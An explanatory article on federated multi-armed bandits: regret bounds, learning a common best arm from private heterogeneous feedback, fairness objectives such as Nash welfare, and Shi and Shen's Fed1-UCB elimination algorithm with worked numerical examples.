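# Federated multi-armed bandits: finding a common best option from private local feedback

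## The setting: many learners, one list of options, private feedback

A federated multi-armed bandit is a learning problem in which many agents choose repeatedly from the same list of options, and each agent sees only the results of its own choices. Their shared goal is to find the option with the best average result across the whole group. An option may do well for one agent and badly for another, so the best option on average need not be the best for any single agent. Computer scientists set out the problem in 2020 and 2021 by combining the multi-armed bandit, a standard mathematical model of learning by trial and error, with federated learning, a way of training a shared model while the data stay with the people or institutions that hold them.

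### A single learner

The name "multi-armed bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payouts must decide which one to play with each coin. The original motivation was clinical trials, in which a doctor must choose a treatment for each new patient while still learning which treatment works. William Thompson studied the problem for this purpose in 1933, as Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) recount in their survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*.

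In the basic model, a learner has $K$ options, called arms, and $T$ steps. At each step it pulls one arm and receives a random reward, but learns nothing about the other arms. The rewards of arm $k$ come independently from a fixed distribution with an unknown mean $\mu_k$.

Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, illustrates the model with a news site that picks a headline for each visitor and records whether the visitor clicks. Suppose visitors click on three headlines with probability 0.30, 0.25 and 0.10. After the site has shown each headline to ten visitors, the second could easily have more clicks than the first. If the site showed only the second headline from then on, it would lose an average of five clicks per hundred visitors compared with showing the first. If it kept showing all three equally often, it would never benefit from what it had learned. Any sensible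 strategy has to mix exploration (trying arms to learn about them) with exploitation (pulling the arm that looks best so far).

Regret measures how well a strategy manages this. Write $\mu_*$ for the highest mean and $\Delta_k = \mu_* - \mu_k$ for the gap of arm $k$, the amount by which it falls short of the best. If $\pi(t)$ is the arm pulled at step $t$ and $N_k(T)$ is the number of times the learner pulls arm $k$ in $T$ steps, then

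$$R(T) = T\mu_* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_{\pi(t)}\right] = \sum_{k}\Delta_k\,\mathbb{E}[N_k(T)].$$

Regret is the expected reward lost compared with always pulling the best arm. Each arm adds its gap times its number of pulls. With a million visitors, always showing the first headline would bring in 300,000 clicks on average. Choosing a headline at random each time would lose about 83,000 of them.

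To do better, a learner needs to know how far to trust its averages. Let $\hat\mu_k$ be the average reward from $n$ pulls of arm $k$, with rewards between 0 and 1. Slivkins uses the radius

$$r_k = \sqrt{\frac{2\log T}{n}},$$

and the probability that $\hat\mu_k$ misses the true mean by more than $r_k$ is then at most $2/T^4$. The range from $\hat\mu_k - r_k$ to $\hat\mu_k + r_k$ is a confidence interval for the true mean. Halving its width takes four times as many pulls.

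Two families of algorithms rest on such intervals. An upper-confidence-bound algorithm, or UCB for short, always pulls the arm with the largest value of $\hat\mu_k + r_k$. An arm can have a high value because its rewards have been good or because the learner has hardly tried it, and either is a reason to pull it. Phased elimination instead pulls every surviving arm equally often for a while, and then discards any arm $k$ whose interval lies wholly below that of another arm $l$:

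$$\hat\mu_k + r_k < \hat\mu_l - r_l.$$

The method repeats this until one arm remains or time runs out. It suits groups of agents because they can all follow the same schedule within a phase and need to exchange results only when the phase ends.

As long as the intervals contain the true means, the interval of an arm with gap $\Delta_k$ can overlap the best arm's only while $\Delta_k \le 4r_k$, which holds for at most about $32\log T/\Delta_k^2$ pulls. Each pull adds $\Delta_k$ to the regret, so the arm adds at most about $32\log T/\Delta_k$ in total. For the three headlines and a million visitors, this bound is roughly 11,000 lost clicks. As in other bandit problems, most of this loss comes from the near-tie, here the second headline. Its gap is a quarter of the third headline's, so ruling it out may take sixteen times as many pulls and lose four times as many clicks.

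Growth in proportion to $\log T$ is very slow, and no algorithm can improve on it in general. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{R(T)}{\log T}\;\ge\;\sum_{k:\,\Delta_k>0}\frac{\Delta_k}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu_k,\mu_*)}.$$

The quantity in the denominator, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how quickly samples from one distribution reveal that they do not come from another. For rewards of 0 or 1 it is

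$$\mathrm{kl}(\mu_k,\mu_*) = \mu_k\log\frac{\mu_k}{\mu_*} + (1-\mu_k)\log\frac{1-\mu_k}{1-\mu_*}.$$

Over a long run, a good learner must pull each inferior arm about $\log T/\mathrm{kl}(\mu_k,\mu_*)$ times, so arms that are harder to tell from the best need more pulls. The bound applies to algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than any power of $T$, whatever the means of the arms. Slivkins explains that some such condition is necessary because an algorithm that always pulls arm 1 has no regret when arm 1 is the best.

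Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's proof compares two cases. In the first, some arm is inferior. The second is identical except that this arm is slightly better than all the others. A learner that pulls the arm too seldom cannot distinguish the two cases, so it behaves the same way in both and keeps missing the best arm in the second. The required number of pulls is logarithmic because wrongly dismissing the best arm can lose reward proportional to $T$, so the probability of doing so must shrink to about $1/T$. That probability falls exponentially with the number of pulls, so a number of pulls proportional to $\log T$ is both necessary and sufficient.

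For the three headlines, the leading term of the Lai–Robbins bound is about 136 clicks, far below the 11,000 in the guarantee for phased elimination. The two bounds differ in their constants, which are loose in the simple argument above. Both grow with $\log T$ and, as long as $\mu_*$ is not close to 0 or 1, with one over the gap.

### Learning without moving the data

Federated learning trains a shared model on data that sit in many places and that their holders cannot or should not hand over. *Federated Optimization* (2016), an early paper on the subject, proposed leaving the training data on people's phones and combining updates computed on each phone. In the usual scheme, each participant improves the current model a little on its own data and sends the change to a central server, which averages the changes and sends the new model back. According to *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly,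 Eichner and colleagues, 2024), Google has trained next-word prediction for its phone keyboard this way, and Apple and Meta have built their own systems. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest server could infer private details from individual updates even when raw data stay on the device. Newer systems add cryptographic aggregation and random noise to prevent this.

A phone that helps train a keyboard model usually has its data already, but an agent in a bandit problem creates its data by choosing arms and sees the result of only one arm at a time. The server therefore has to coordinate the agents while the data are still coming in, a difficulty that Shi, Shen and Yang (2021) stress in *Federated Multi-armed Bandits with Personalization*.

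### The federated bandit

Shi and Shen (2021), in *Federated Multi-Armed Bandits*, set up the problem with $M$ agents, $K$ arms and a server. At every step each agent pulls one arm. When agent $m$ pulls arm $k$, it sees a noisy result with mean $\mu_{k,m}$, the agent's own mean for that arm. The noise of a single pull has size $\sigma$. Own means generally differ from agent to agent, and this is what "heterogeneous feedback" refers to (many papers write "non-IID"). The value of arm $k$ to the group is its common mean,

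$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mu_{k,m},$$

at least when the group is fixed; Shi and Shen also treat agents who are a random sample from a larger population. The arm with the highest common mean is the common best arm, and the arm with the highest own mean for a given agent is that agent's own best arm.

The server pulls no arms, and the agents do not talk to one another directly. From time to time each agent sends the server a summary, typically its average result for every arm still in play. The server combines the summaries and replies with an instruction, such as a list of arms to drop. One such exchange is a communication round. Messages are costly in many applications, so Shi and Shen charge for them. If $\pi_m(t)$ is the arm that agent $m$ pulls at step $t$, $T_c$ is the number of rounds and $C$ is the price of one agent's part in a round, the regret of the group is

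$$R(T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(\mu_* - \mu_{\pi_m(t)}\bigr)\right] + C\,M\,T_c,$$

where $\mu_*$ is now the highest common mean.

The agents' own means $\mu_{k,m}$ enter this formula only through their average. In an ordinary bandit, the learner gets its information from the same reward it is trying to collect. In a federated bandit, an agent observes its own feedback, but its score depends on the common mean of the arm it pulls. For example, an arm could have an own mean of 0.9 for some agent but a common mean of 0.4, while the common best arm has a common mean of 0.6. Each time the agent pulls the first arm, it will probably see a success, but it will add 0.2 to the group's regret and cannot detect that loss from its own feedback. No agent can observe the common reward, which Shi and colleagues describe as virtual because it is the average result if all $M$ agents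 had pulled the same arm at the same moment.

The clearest practical case, an example from Shi and Shen, is a base station that must choose one radio channel for a whole cell, for instance to broadcast control information. Whether a channel is free depends on location, and the station needs one that is often free on average across the area it covers. It cannot measure this average from its own fixed position, but phones across the cell can test the channels where they are and report back. The phones' observations differ from what is scored, because a test shows only whether a channel is free at one spot, while the benefit comes later, when the station uses the channel for everybody.

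Their other example is a recommender system that wants to show new customers the most popular item. Privacy rules or company policy may keep existing users' records on their own devices. Each device then gives a skewed view of what is popular, and the server can work only with aggregates. The common mean is a natural target for a newcomer about whom the system knows nothing, but less so for an existing customer with known tastes, so Shi and colleagues let each agent pursue a mixture of the common mean and its own mean.

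Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Bandit*, start with the example of hospitals comparing treatments. Patients, equipment and staff training vary between hospitals, so each hospital gets a biased estimate of how well a treatment works. Privacy regulation makes pooling patient records slow and expensive, but a hospital can more easily agree to exchange results with a few others. Their model therefore has no server. Agents pass information to their neighbours in a network, and each tries to keep its own regret low. The formula for the common mean is the same as above, but Zhu and colleagues interpret it as the true quality of a treatment once the local biases cancel out. That interpretation fits differences in measurement better than real differences between patients. If one hospital's patients respond differently, the average may mislead their doctors. Zhu and colleagues concede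 that bias in the data probably calls for a contextual bandit, which takes the features of each case into account, and they offer the simpler problem as a foundation for it.

### Neighbouring problems

Researchers had studied bandits with many agents for years before this, mostly in two forms that are easy to confuse with the federated one. In a cooperative bandit all agents face identical arms, so that $\mu_{k,m}$ is the same for every $m$. A lone agent could find the best arm without any help, and communication only makes the search faster. How much faster is clear from a result of Barnea, Lancewicki and Mansour (2024), in *Individual Regret in Cooperative Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*. For agents on any connected network, they prove that the regret of each one is at most of order

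$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k:\,\Delta_k>0}\frac{\log T}{\Delta_k} + K^2 + K\sqrt{\log T}.$$

The first term is a single agent's regret divided by the number of agents, so it becomes negligible with enough agents. The remaining terms do not depend on the gaps. Messages in a federated bandit have a more basic function, because an agent cannot learn other agents' means from its own pulls, however many it makes.

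*A Survey on Multi-player Bandits* (Boursier and Perchet, 2022) describes the second form, in which agents who pull the same arm at the same time collide and receive nothing. The application is again radio, but here each device needs a channel for its own transmissions, and two devices on the same channel interfere with each other. The best outcome assigns agents to different arms so as to maximise the sum of their own mean rewards, which requires at least as many arms as agents. In a federated bandit, the best outcome is for all agents to pull the same arm, which they can do without colliding.

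The phrase "federated bandit" is slightly older than the problem described here. Several papers in 2020 used it or something close to it, including work on privacy in which all agents had identical arms. Two groups introduced the version with heterogeneous feedback and a common goal at about the same time. Zhu and colleagues released their paper in October 2020, and Shi and Shen released theirs in January 2021. Zhu and colleagues call Shi and Shen's work a "parallel contribution", and Shi and Shen note that the network problem resembles their own model of a fixed group. Later papers have kept the goal but changed the assumptions. *Doubly Adversarial Federated Bandits* (Yi and Vojnovic, 2023) drops fixed means and lets an adversary set the loss of every arm for each agent at each step. The agents still look for the arm with the lowest total loss averaged over the group.

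## Why agents would aim at one common option, and why none can find it alone

Suppose three agents choose repeatedly among four arms, with these means:

| Arm | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Common mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Arm D is the common best arm, even though agent 1 does better with A, agent 2 with B and agent 3 with C.

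### When the common best arm is the right goal

If each agent keeps the reward it sees, the agents have no reason to agree on D. They get 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.4 per step in total by pulling their own best arms, but only 1.8 by all pulling D. Three customers who listen to music separately are in this position, and a service that played them all the same song would serve each one worse.

Suppose the means stay the same, but the agents are now phones that test channels for a base station. The reward is now defined for the whole system, so every pull counts at the arm's common mean. A pull of A by agent 1 is then worth 0.5, although agent 1 finds the channel free nine times out of ten. If the agents choose separately, their pulls are worth a total of 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.2 per step, compared with 1.8 if they all pull D.

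D is also the right choice if the agents keep their own rewards but have to share a single arm, as when a company sets one policy for all its employees. They then cannot earn the total of 2.4, because it requires three different arms at once. D yields 1.8 per step, A 1.5, B 1.2 and C 0.9.

The case for a common goal therefore depends on a shared benefit or a shared decision, and some papers assume neither. Xu and Klabjan (2023), in *Decentralized Randomly Distributed Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit with Heterogeneous Rewards*, define the best arm by the average over agents but credit each agent with its own mean for the arm it pulls:

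$$R(T) = T\mu_* - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mu_{\pi_m(t),\,m}.$$

In the four-arm example, agents who ignore one another each earn 0.8 per step on average, while the benchmark $\mu_*$ is 0.6. Their regret is −0.2 per step, lower than the zero regret they would have if they all played D. Low regret under this formula therefore does not show that the agents have found the common best arm, and a group that did find it could have earned more by never cooperating.

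Even when the benefit is shared, D is best for the group as a whole but not for every member. Agent 1 would still prefer the station to use channel A, which is nearly always free at its location, and an agent with such a preference may refuse to pursue the common goal.

### One true value behind biased feedback

This conflict disappears if the agents' own means for an arm are only biased measurements of one true value, as in the hospital example of Zhu and colleagues. Each agent then earns the true reward of the arm it pulls but cannot observe it. Hospital 1 overestimates treatment A, which works half the time, because of something about its staff, equipment or record-keeping.

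To see what this reading requires, write $\theta_k$ for the true value of arm $k$ and $b_{k,m}$ for the bias of agent $m$, so that $\mu_{k,m} = \theta_k + b_{k,m}$. Averaging over the agents gives

$$\mu_k = \theta_k + \bar b_k, \qquad \bar b_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} b_{k,m}.$$

Zhu and colleagues treat this average as the true value, so they in effect assume that $\bar b_k = 0$ for every arm. The agents cannot check this assumption, because none of them ever observes the true reward.

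If the biases do not cancel, the average may still lead to the right arm. Let $*$ be the arm with the highest true value. It also has the highest average as long as, for every other arm $k$,

$$\bar b_k - \bar b_* < \theta_* - \theta_k.$$

An error shared by many agents can lead them to agree on the wrong arm if it favours particular arms, but it does no harm if it raises all arms equally. Suppose every hospital records recovery after one week, and treatment D works quickly but patients often relapse. Each hospital might then estimate D's value at 0.6 when it is really 0.4, below A's 0.5. The hospitals would still agree on D and lose an average of 0.1 per patient. More patients would only narrow the confidence intervals around the wrong value, and more hospitals would not help if they kept records in the same way.

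Independent errors are less serious if there are enough agents. In a small fixed group, they would cancel exactly only by coincidence. If each agent's bias is a separate random draw with mean zero and standard deviation 0.3, the average bias over three agents has a standard deviation of 0.17, which is larger than the gap between D and A. With a hundred agents, it falls to 0.03. Shi and Shen use a similar model, in which agents are drawn from a larger population and each agent's own mean matches the common mean only in expectation.

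Zhu and colleagues note that a weighted average could replace the plain one. The choice of weights can change which option is best. If agent 1 has weight $w_1$ and the weights sum to 1, the value of A is $0.3 + 0.6w_1$, so A overtakes D once agent 1 has more than half the weight. B needs a weight of more than 2/3 on agent 2, and C more than 5/6 on agent 3. Weights could correct for a hospital with poor records if somebody knew which one it was. Nobody can tell from the feedback alone, since a hospital that disagrees with all the others may be the only accurate one.

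### Why no agent can find the common best arm alone

Whatever their reason for wanting the common best arm, no agent can identify it from its own feedback alone. The proof compares two worlds that look identical to agent 1.

The first world is the four-arm example, where D is the common best arm and every other arm's common mean is at least 0.1 lower. The second world differs only in A's local mean for agents 2 and 3, which is 0.6 instead of 0.3. A's common mean is then (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.7, so A is the common best arm, 0.1 above D.

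Suppose agent 1 receives no messages. Its choices can depend only on its own past feedback and perhaps on some coin flips, and these have the same distribution in both worlds. The expected number of times it pulls D in $T$ steps, $n$, is therefore also the same. In the first world, every pull of another arm costs at least 0.1. In the second, every pull of D costs 0.1. Counting only the pulls of agent 1, valued at their common means, its regret in the two worlds satisfies

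$$R_1(T) \ge 0.1\,(T-n), \qquad R_2(T) \ge 0.1\,n, \qquad R_1(T) + R_2(T) \ge 0.1\,T.$$

In at least one world, the regret is at least $0.05\,T$, which is 50,000 or more over a million steps. Over the same million steps, always pulling D would give zero regret in the first world, but only by luck, and a regret of 100,000 in the second.

In the two-case proof for a single learner, about $\log T$ pulls of an arm were enough to tell the cases apart. Here agent 1's feedback is the same in both worlds, so no number of pulls will help.

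The result does not depend on the particular numbers. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and there are $M \geq 3$ agents, an agent that knows its own means perfectly cannot rule out any arm as the common best. Its own means for two arms differ by at most 1, so it contributes at most $1/M$ to the difference between their common means. The other agents can contribute up to $(M-1)/M$ in the opposite direction.

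Xu and Klabjan (2023), in *Regret Lower Bounds in Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit*, give two constructions for an agent cut off from the network. In one, there are two arms, and a coin toss at the start determines whether the first arm always gives one of the other agents a reward of 0 or always gives it 1. Every other reward is ½. The isolated agent always observes ½ from both arms, so no algorithm can do better than guess which arm has the higher mean reward across all agents. When regret is measured by these common means, each pull of the wrong arm adds $1/(2M)$ to regret, where $M$ is the number of agents.

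In their other construction, the first arm has mean $\Delta$ for every agent except the isolated one, whose second arm has mean $2\Delta$. All other means are zero. With four or more agents, the first arm is the common best. Any algorithm that works well for a single learner will lead the isolated agent to the second arm, which is the wrong one for the group. This too is a loss only if each pull is scored by the arm's common mean. Xu and Klabjan again use the own-mean formula for regret in this paper, and it makes the group's regret negative when the isolated agent chooses the second arm.

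Messages solve the problem only if the other agents have data on the arms being compared. To compare A with D, agent 1 needs to know how both arms perform for agents 2 and 3. But agent 2 does best with B and agent 3 with C. If all three agents pulled only their own best arms, they could share every result and still know nothing about D. A federated algorithm must therefore have agents pull arms that look poor to them, because the others need the results. Each agent then needs to share only its average reward for each arm.

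### Whether the average is the right common goal

In the four-arm example, aiming for the highest average treats everyone well. If the agents must share one arm, D gives each of them 0.6, whereas taking turns with A, B and C would give each 0.4. But maximising the average can also favour one group over another. *Fair Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (Hossain, Micha and Shah, 2021) describes ten agents who share two arms. Four agents receive 1 from the first arm and 0 from the second, and the other six receive the reverse. The second arm has the higher average, 0.6 against 0.4, so a learner that maximises the average will pull it forever and the four will never receive anything. Hossain and colleagues call this the "tyranny of the majority".

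Their alternative is to look for the best mixture of arms instead of the best arm. Let $p_k$ be the probability of pulling arm $k$. Agent $m$ then expects a reward of $\sum_k p_k\mu_{k,m}$ per step, and the Nash welfare of the mixture is the product of these expectations:

$$\mathrm{NW}(p) = \prod_{m=1}^{M}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\,\mu_{k,m}\right).$$

The product is zero if any agent expects zero reward, so maximising it gives every agent a positive expected reward whenever possible. In the ten-agent case, choosing the first arm with probability $p$ gives a Nash welfare of $p^4(1-p)^6$, which is highest at $p = 0.4$, so each arm is chosen in proportion to the number of agents who prefer it. The total expected reward is 5.2 per step, lower than the 6 obtained by maximising the average. Maximising the reward of the worst-off agent would lead to equal probabilities and a total of 5, and Hossain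 and colleagues present Nash welfare as a compromise between these two rules.

The mixture with the highest Nash welfare also does not depend on the units in which agents measure their rewards. If agent 1 tripled all its reported rewards, the Nash welfare of every mixture would triple, so the best mixture would stay the same. Under the plain average, the same change would make A the best option instead of D.

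Some critics object to judging fairness by rewards at all. Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, argue that people also value having a say, and point to research in which people resented a favourable court ruling because the judge had not heard them out. Their rule gives each agent control of $1/M$ of the total probability, which must go to that agent's favourite arm or arms. With ten agents and two arms, this leads to the same mixture as Nash welfare, but the four-arm example separates the two:

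| Objective | Ten agents, two arms | Three agents, four arms |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | Second arm always | D always: 0.6 each |
| Highest reward for the worst-off | 0.5 and 0.5 | D always: 0.6 each |
| Nash welfare | 0.4 and 0.6 | D always: 0.6 each |
| Equal say | 0.4 and 0.6 | A, B and C in turn: 0.4 each |

D also maximises Nash welfare, the product of the agents' rewards, because no mixture of the four arms gives the agents more than 0.6 on average, and for a given total a product is largest when its factors are equal. Equal say rules D out because it is no agent's favourite, so every agent loses a third of its reward. Caiata and colleagues accept such losses in principle. They hold that a good second choice cannot make up for a lack of influence, and that any resulting inefficiency is not a defect.

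They also give a case in which Nash welfare gives an agent's favourite arm no weight. One agent values two arms at 1 and 0.99, and the other values them at 0 and 1. Nash welfare is highest when the second arm is always chosen. Equal say would split the probability evenly, which raises the first agent's reward from 0.99 to 0.995 and cuts the second agent's from 1 to 0.5. This is a weak argument against Nash welfare unless having a say matters a great deal in itself. Equal say may usually lose much less than this. In 7,776 generated examples with known means, Caiata and colleagues found that it kept 97% of the highest possible total on average. It loses a lot when, as with D, there is a good compromise that no agent ranks first.

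### Learning a fair mixture

Hossain and colleagues study a single decision-maker who pulls one arm for everybody and then sees every agent's reward. They define regret as the Nash welfare lost compared with the best mixture, and prove that a version of UCB keeps it to order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, whatever the gaps between arms. This dependence on $T$ is the best possible for guarantees of this kind, but they did not know how to carry out one of the algorithm's steps efficiently. Jones, Nguyễn and Nguyen (2022), in *An Efficient Algorithm for Fair Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandit with Low Regret*, gave an efficient algorithm and improved the bound to order $\sqrt{MKT} + MK$, again up to logarithmic factors.

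These guarantees are weaker than they look when there are many agents, because a product of many numbers below 1 is tiny. In the ten-agent case, the best mixture has a Nash welfare of about 0.0012, so excluding the minority completely adds only that much regret per step. Ignoring constants and logarithms, $\sqrt{MKT}$ is larger than this worst possible total loss for the first 14 million steps. *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization* (Zhang, Vuong and Luo, 2024) instead uses the geometric mean, which is the $M$-th root of the product. The best mixture is the same when the means are fixed, but its value is 0.51, so excluding the minority adds 0.51 to the regret per step.

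Private feedback makes this harder, because common means no longer contain enough information to find the best mixture. The two arms in the ten-agent case have common means of 0.4 and 0.6. If each agent's own means were also 0.4 and 0.6, all ten would prefer the second arm, and Nash welfare would put all the probability there. The best mixture depends on who disagrees with whom, so the agents have to exchange more than the averages that suffice for finding D.

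In *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits*, Wang and Xu (2026) study this problem for agents who communicate over a network whose links change at random. Each pull yields scores on several criteria, such as the speed and cost of a treatment. The agents differ in their mean scores and in the weights they place on the criteria. Wang and Xu treat the differences in scores as noise and average the scores over all agents, but keep the differences in weights. An arm's value to agent $j$ is its average score on each criterion, weighted by $j$'s preferences. Averaging thus cancels the biases in the agents' feedback, but their interests still conflict because they weight the criteria differently.

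Wang and Xu measure regret in two ways. One arm beats another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. An arm's Pareto regret is the smallest amount that must be added to all its scores so that no other arm beats it, which is zero if none already does. Nash regret is the loss of Nash welfare, as before. Their bounds are of order $\log T$ for Pareto regret, or $\sqrt T$ regardless of the gaps, and $T^{3/4}$ for Nash regret. They attribute the difference to fairness, saying that agents with different means cannot pool their observations as if they came from one source, so each agent learns more slowly.

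This is weak evidence that fairness itself slows learning. Pareto regret is an easier target, since an arm can be Pareto optimal and still be terrible for some agents. The outlined proof of the logarithmic bound also has a problem. It requires a confidence radius to shrink below half an arm's gap, but the radius includes a constant larger than any possible gap.

A simpler method should beat the $T^{3/4}$ rate that Wang and Xu call unavoidable. Every agent could pull every arm about $T^{2/3}$ times, average its scores with the other agents' over the network, and then follow the mixture that looks best. For a fixed number of agents and arms, exploration adds a loss of order $T^{2/3}$. The remaining estimation error, of order $T^{-1/3}$, adds another loss of order $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ steps.

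Wang and Xu's experiments give clearer evidence that agents need to communicate. With four agents, five arms and two criteria, they compared their fair algorithm with a version in which agents knew one another's preferences but did not share their estimates. That version's regret did not level off over 1,500 steps, because each agent averaged only its own scores.

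## Finding the common best arm for a fixed group of agents

Shi and Shen's Fed1-UCB algorithm finds the common best arm for a fixed group of agents, a setting they call the exact model. Despite its name, it works by phased elimination.

### The algorithm

All $K$ arms are in play at the start. Phase $p$ then runs as follows:

1. Each agent pulls every surviving arm $f(p)$ times.
2. Each agent sends the server its average result for every surviving arm, over all its pulls so far.
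3. For each arm, the server averages the $M$ numbers it has received. The result, $\bar\mu_k(p)$, is its estimate of the common mean.
4. The server discards the arms that are clearly worse than the leader and sends every agent the list of survivors.

When only one arm is left, the agents pull it for the remaining steps and send no more messages.

In the four-arm example, the server will probably discard C first, then B, then A. Agent 2 has to give up B although B has succeeded for it eight times out of ten. Until then it also has to keep pulling A and C, which are bad for it.

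As with a single learner, an arm is clearly worse when its confidence interval lies below the leader's. The interval now runs from $\bar\mu_k(p) - B_p$ to $\bar\mu_k(p) + B_p$, with

$$B_p = \sqrt{\frac{6\sigma^2\log T}{M\,F(p)}},$$

where $F(p) = f(1) + \dots + f(p)$ is the number of times each agent has pulled a surviving arm.

The width $B_p$ follows from the variance of the server's estimate. One agent's average over $F(p)$ pulls has variance $\sigma^2/F(p)$. The agents' noise is independent, so the average of $M$ such averages has variance

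$$\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\sigma^2}{F(p)} = \frac{\sigma^2}{M\,F(p)}.$$

This formula has no term for the differences between agents. Agent 1's high results for A and the low results of agents 2 and 3 have the same weights in every estimate, so the estimate's expected value is exactly the common mean and the differences add no noise.

If the noise is normal, or has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the estimate misses the common mean by more than $B_p$ with probability at most

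$$2\exp\left(-\frac{B_p^2\,M\,F(p)}{2\sigma^2}\right) = 2\exp(-3\log T) = \frac{2}{T^3}.$$

There are $K$ arms and at most $T$ phases, so the chance of any miss during the run is at most $2K/T^2$. At worst, a miss could make all $M$ agents pull a bad arm for all $T$ steps, but misses are so rare that they add almost nothing to the expected regret.

### What the group loses

The group's regret is the sum of the gaps over all its agents' pulls, plus a penalty of $C$, in units of reward, for each agent in each communication round. If $C = 1$, one agent's report adds as much regret as ten pulls of an arm with a gap of 0.1.

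As long as no estimate misses by more than $B_p$, the common best arm survives every phase. By the same reasoning as for a single learner, the server discards arm $k$ at the latest when $4B_p \le \Delta_k$, which is the same as

$$M\,F(p) \;\ge\; \frac{96\,\sigma^2\log T}{\Delta_k^2}.$$

Write $p_k$ for the first phase in which this holds, and $p_{\max}$ for the largest of these numbers. Shi and Shen's regret theorem then gives

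$$R(T) \;\le\; \sum_{k:\,\Delta_k>0}\Delta_k\,M\,F(p_k) \;+\; C\,M\,p_{\max},$$

apart from a remainder that does not grow with $T$. Without the rounding up to whole phases, each arm would add $96\sigma^2\log T/\Delta_k$ to the first sum.

The number of agents no longer appears in that expression because ruling out an arm takes a certain total number of pulls, which a larger group divides among more agents. Suppose the four-arm example runs for a million steps with $\sigma = 0.5$, which is large enough for any rewards between 0 and 1. Arm A has a gap of 0.1, so the group needs at most about 33,000 pulls of A. That is about 11,000 per agent with three agents, or about 1,100 per agent with thirty, if the common means stay the same.

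B and C need about 8,300 and 3,700 pulls, because their gaps are larger. The three agents together then lose at most about 6,100 from exploration. Without messages, a single agent loses at least 50,000 in one of the two worlds described earlier.

A larger group could not reduce the total by much either. Suppose every agent's own mean for arm $k$ rose by slightly more than $\Delta_k$, enough to make it the common best arm. A pull of the arm is equally informative about this change whichever agent makes it. By the reasoning behind the Lai–Robbins bound, the group therefore needs about $2\sigma^2\log T/\Delta_k^2$ pulls of the arm in total when the noise is normal. In the example, that is about 690 pulls of A, while the guarantee for Fed1-UCB allows 48 times as many. Both numbers grow with $\log T$ and with $1/\Delta_k^2$, and neither depends on $M$.

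### How often to report

The remaining choice is the schedule $f(p)$. If agents report after a single pull of each surviving arm, the three agents in the example may need 11,000 rounds to rule out A. At $C = 1$, the communication loss would be 33,000, more than five times the loss from exploration. In general, the communication loss from ruling out an arm this way is $C/\Delta_k$ times the loss from pulling it.

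Shi and Shen's solution is to lengthen the phases in proportion to the logarithm of the horizon, $f(p) = \lceil\kappa\log T\rceil$ for some constant $\kappa$. The number of pulls that an arm requires also grows with $\log T$, so the two cancel:

$$p_{\max} \;\le\; \left\lceil\frac{96\,\sigma^2}{\kappa\,M\,\Delta_{\min}^2}\right\rceil, \qquad C\,M\,p_{\max} \;\le\; C\left(\frac{96\,\sigma^2}{\kappa\,\Delta_{\min}^2} + M\right),$$

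where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest gap. With $\kappa = 10$ and a million steps, a phase has 139 pulls of each arm, and three agents need at most 80 rounds. Over a million million steps, a phase has 277 pulls and they still need at most 80 rounds.

Phases of fixed length become wasteful in large groups, however, because every agent completes at least one. The table gives the worst case for arm A with $\kappa = 10$, $C = 1$ and a million steps, for groups with the same common means:

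| Agents | Pulls of A by each agent | Pulls of A in total | Rounds | Charge for messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11,120 | 33,360 | 80 | 240 |
| 30 | 1,112 | 33,360 | 8 | 240 |
| 300 | 139 | 41,700 | 1 | 300 |
| 3,000 | 139 | 417,000 | 1 | 3,000 |

Shi and Shen describe the regret as independent of the number of agents "with a careful choice of the update periodicity". In this example, that holds up to about 240 agents. A larger group could use a smaller $\kappa$ to avoid the extra pulls, but every agent must still pull each arm and report at least once, so communication adds at least $CM$ to the regret.

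The agents could also double the length of each phase, so that $f(p) = 2^p$. The three agents would then need only 13 rounds instead of 80, but they might pull an arm for much longer than necessary before the next report. In the worst case, each would pull A 16,382 times instead of 11,120. Across all three inferior arms, doubling would add about 3,100 to the exploration loss and save 201 reports, so it would reduce the total loss only if each report added more than about 15 units of loss. The communication loss would also no longer have a constant bound, although the number of rounds grows only as $\log \log T$.

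### The simulation

Shi and Shen tested Fed1-UCB on simulated radio channels, with ten arms, a gap of 0.02 and noise of size 0.5. They ran it with five and with ten agents, counted a loss of $C = 1$ per report and averaged the results over 100 runs. Their published code defaults to five agents and $\kappa = 10$. They compared Fed1-UCB with a single learner that sits at the server and needs no messages, and with a version of Fed1-UCB that communicates at every step.

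If the single learner receives common rewards with the same amount of noise, it needs as many pulls as the whole group. The theory therefore predicts that the federated agents should lose about as much in total as the single learner, not counting the loss added for messages. It also predicts that doubling the group from five to ten agents should make little difference to that total.

With such a small gap, however, constant communication should add far more loss than the pulls themselves. Over a million steps, the theorem allows about 829,000 pulls of an arm that is 0.02 below the best, for a loss of about 16,600. If the agents reported after every pull of that arm, the communication loss could reach 829,000. With $\kappa = 10$, it would be about 6,000 for either group size.

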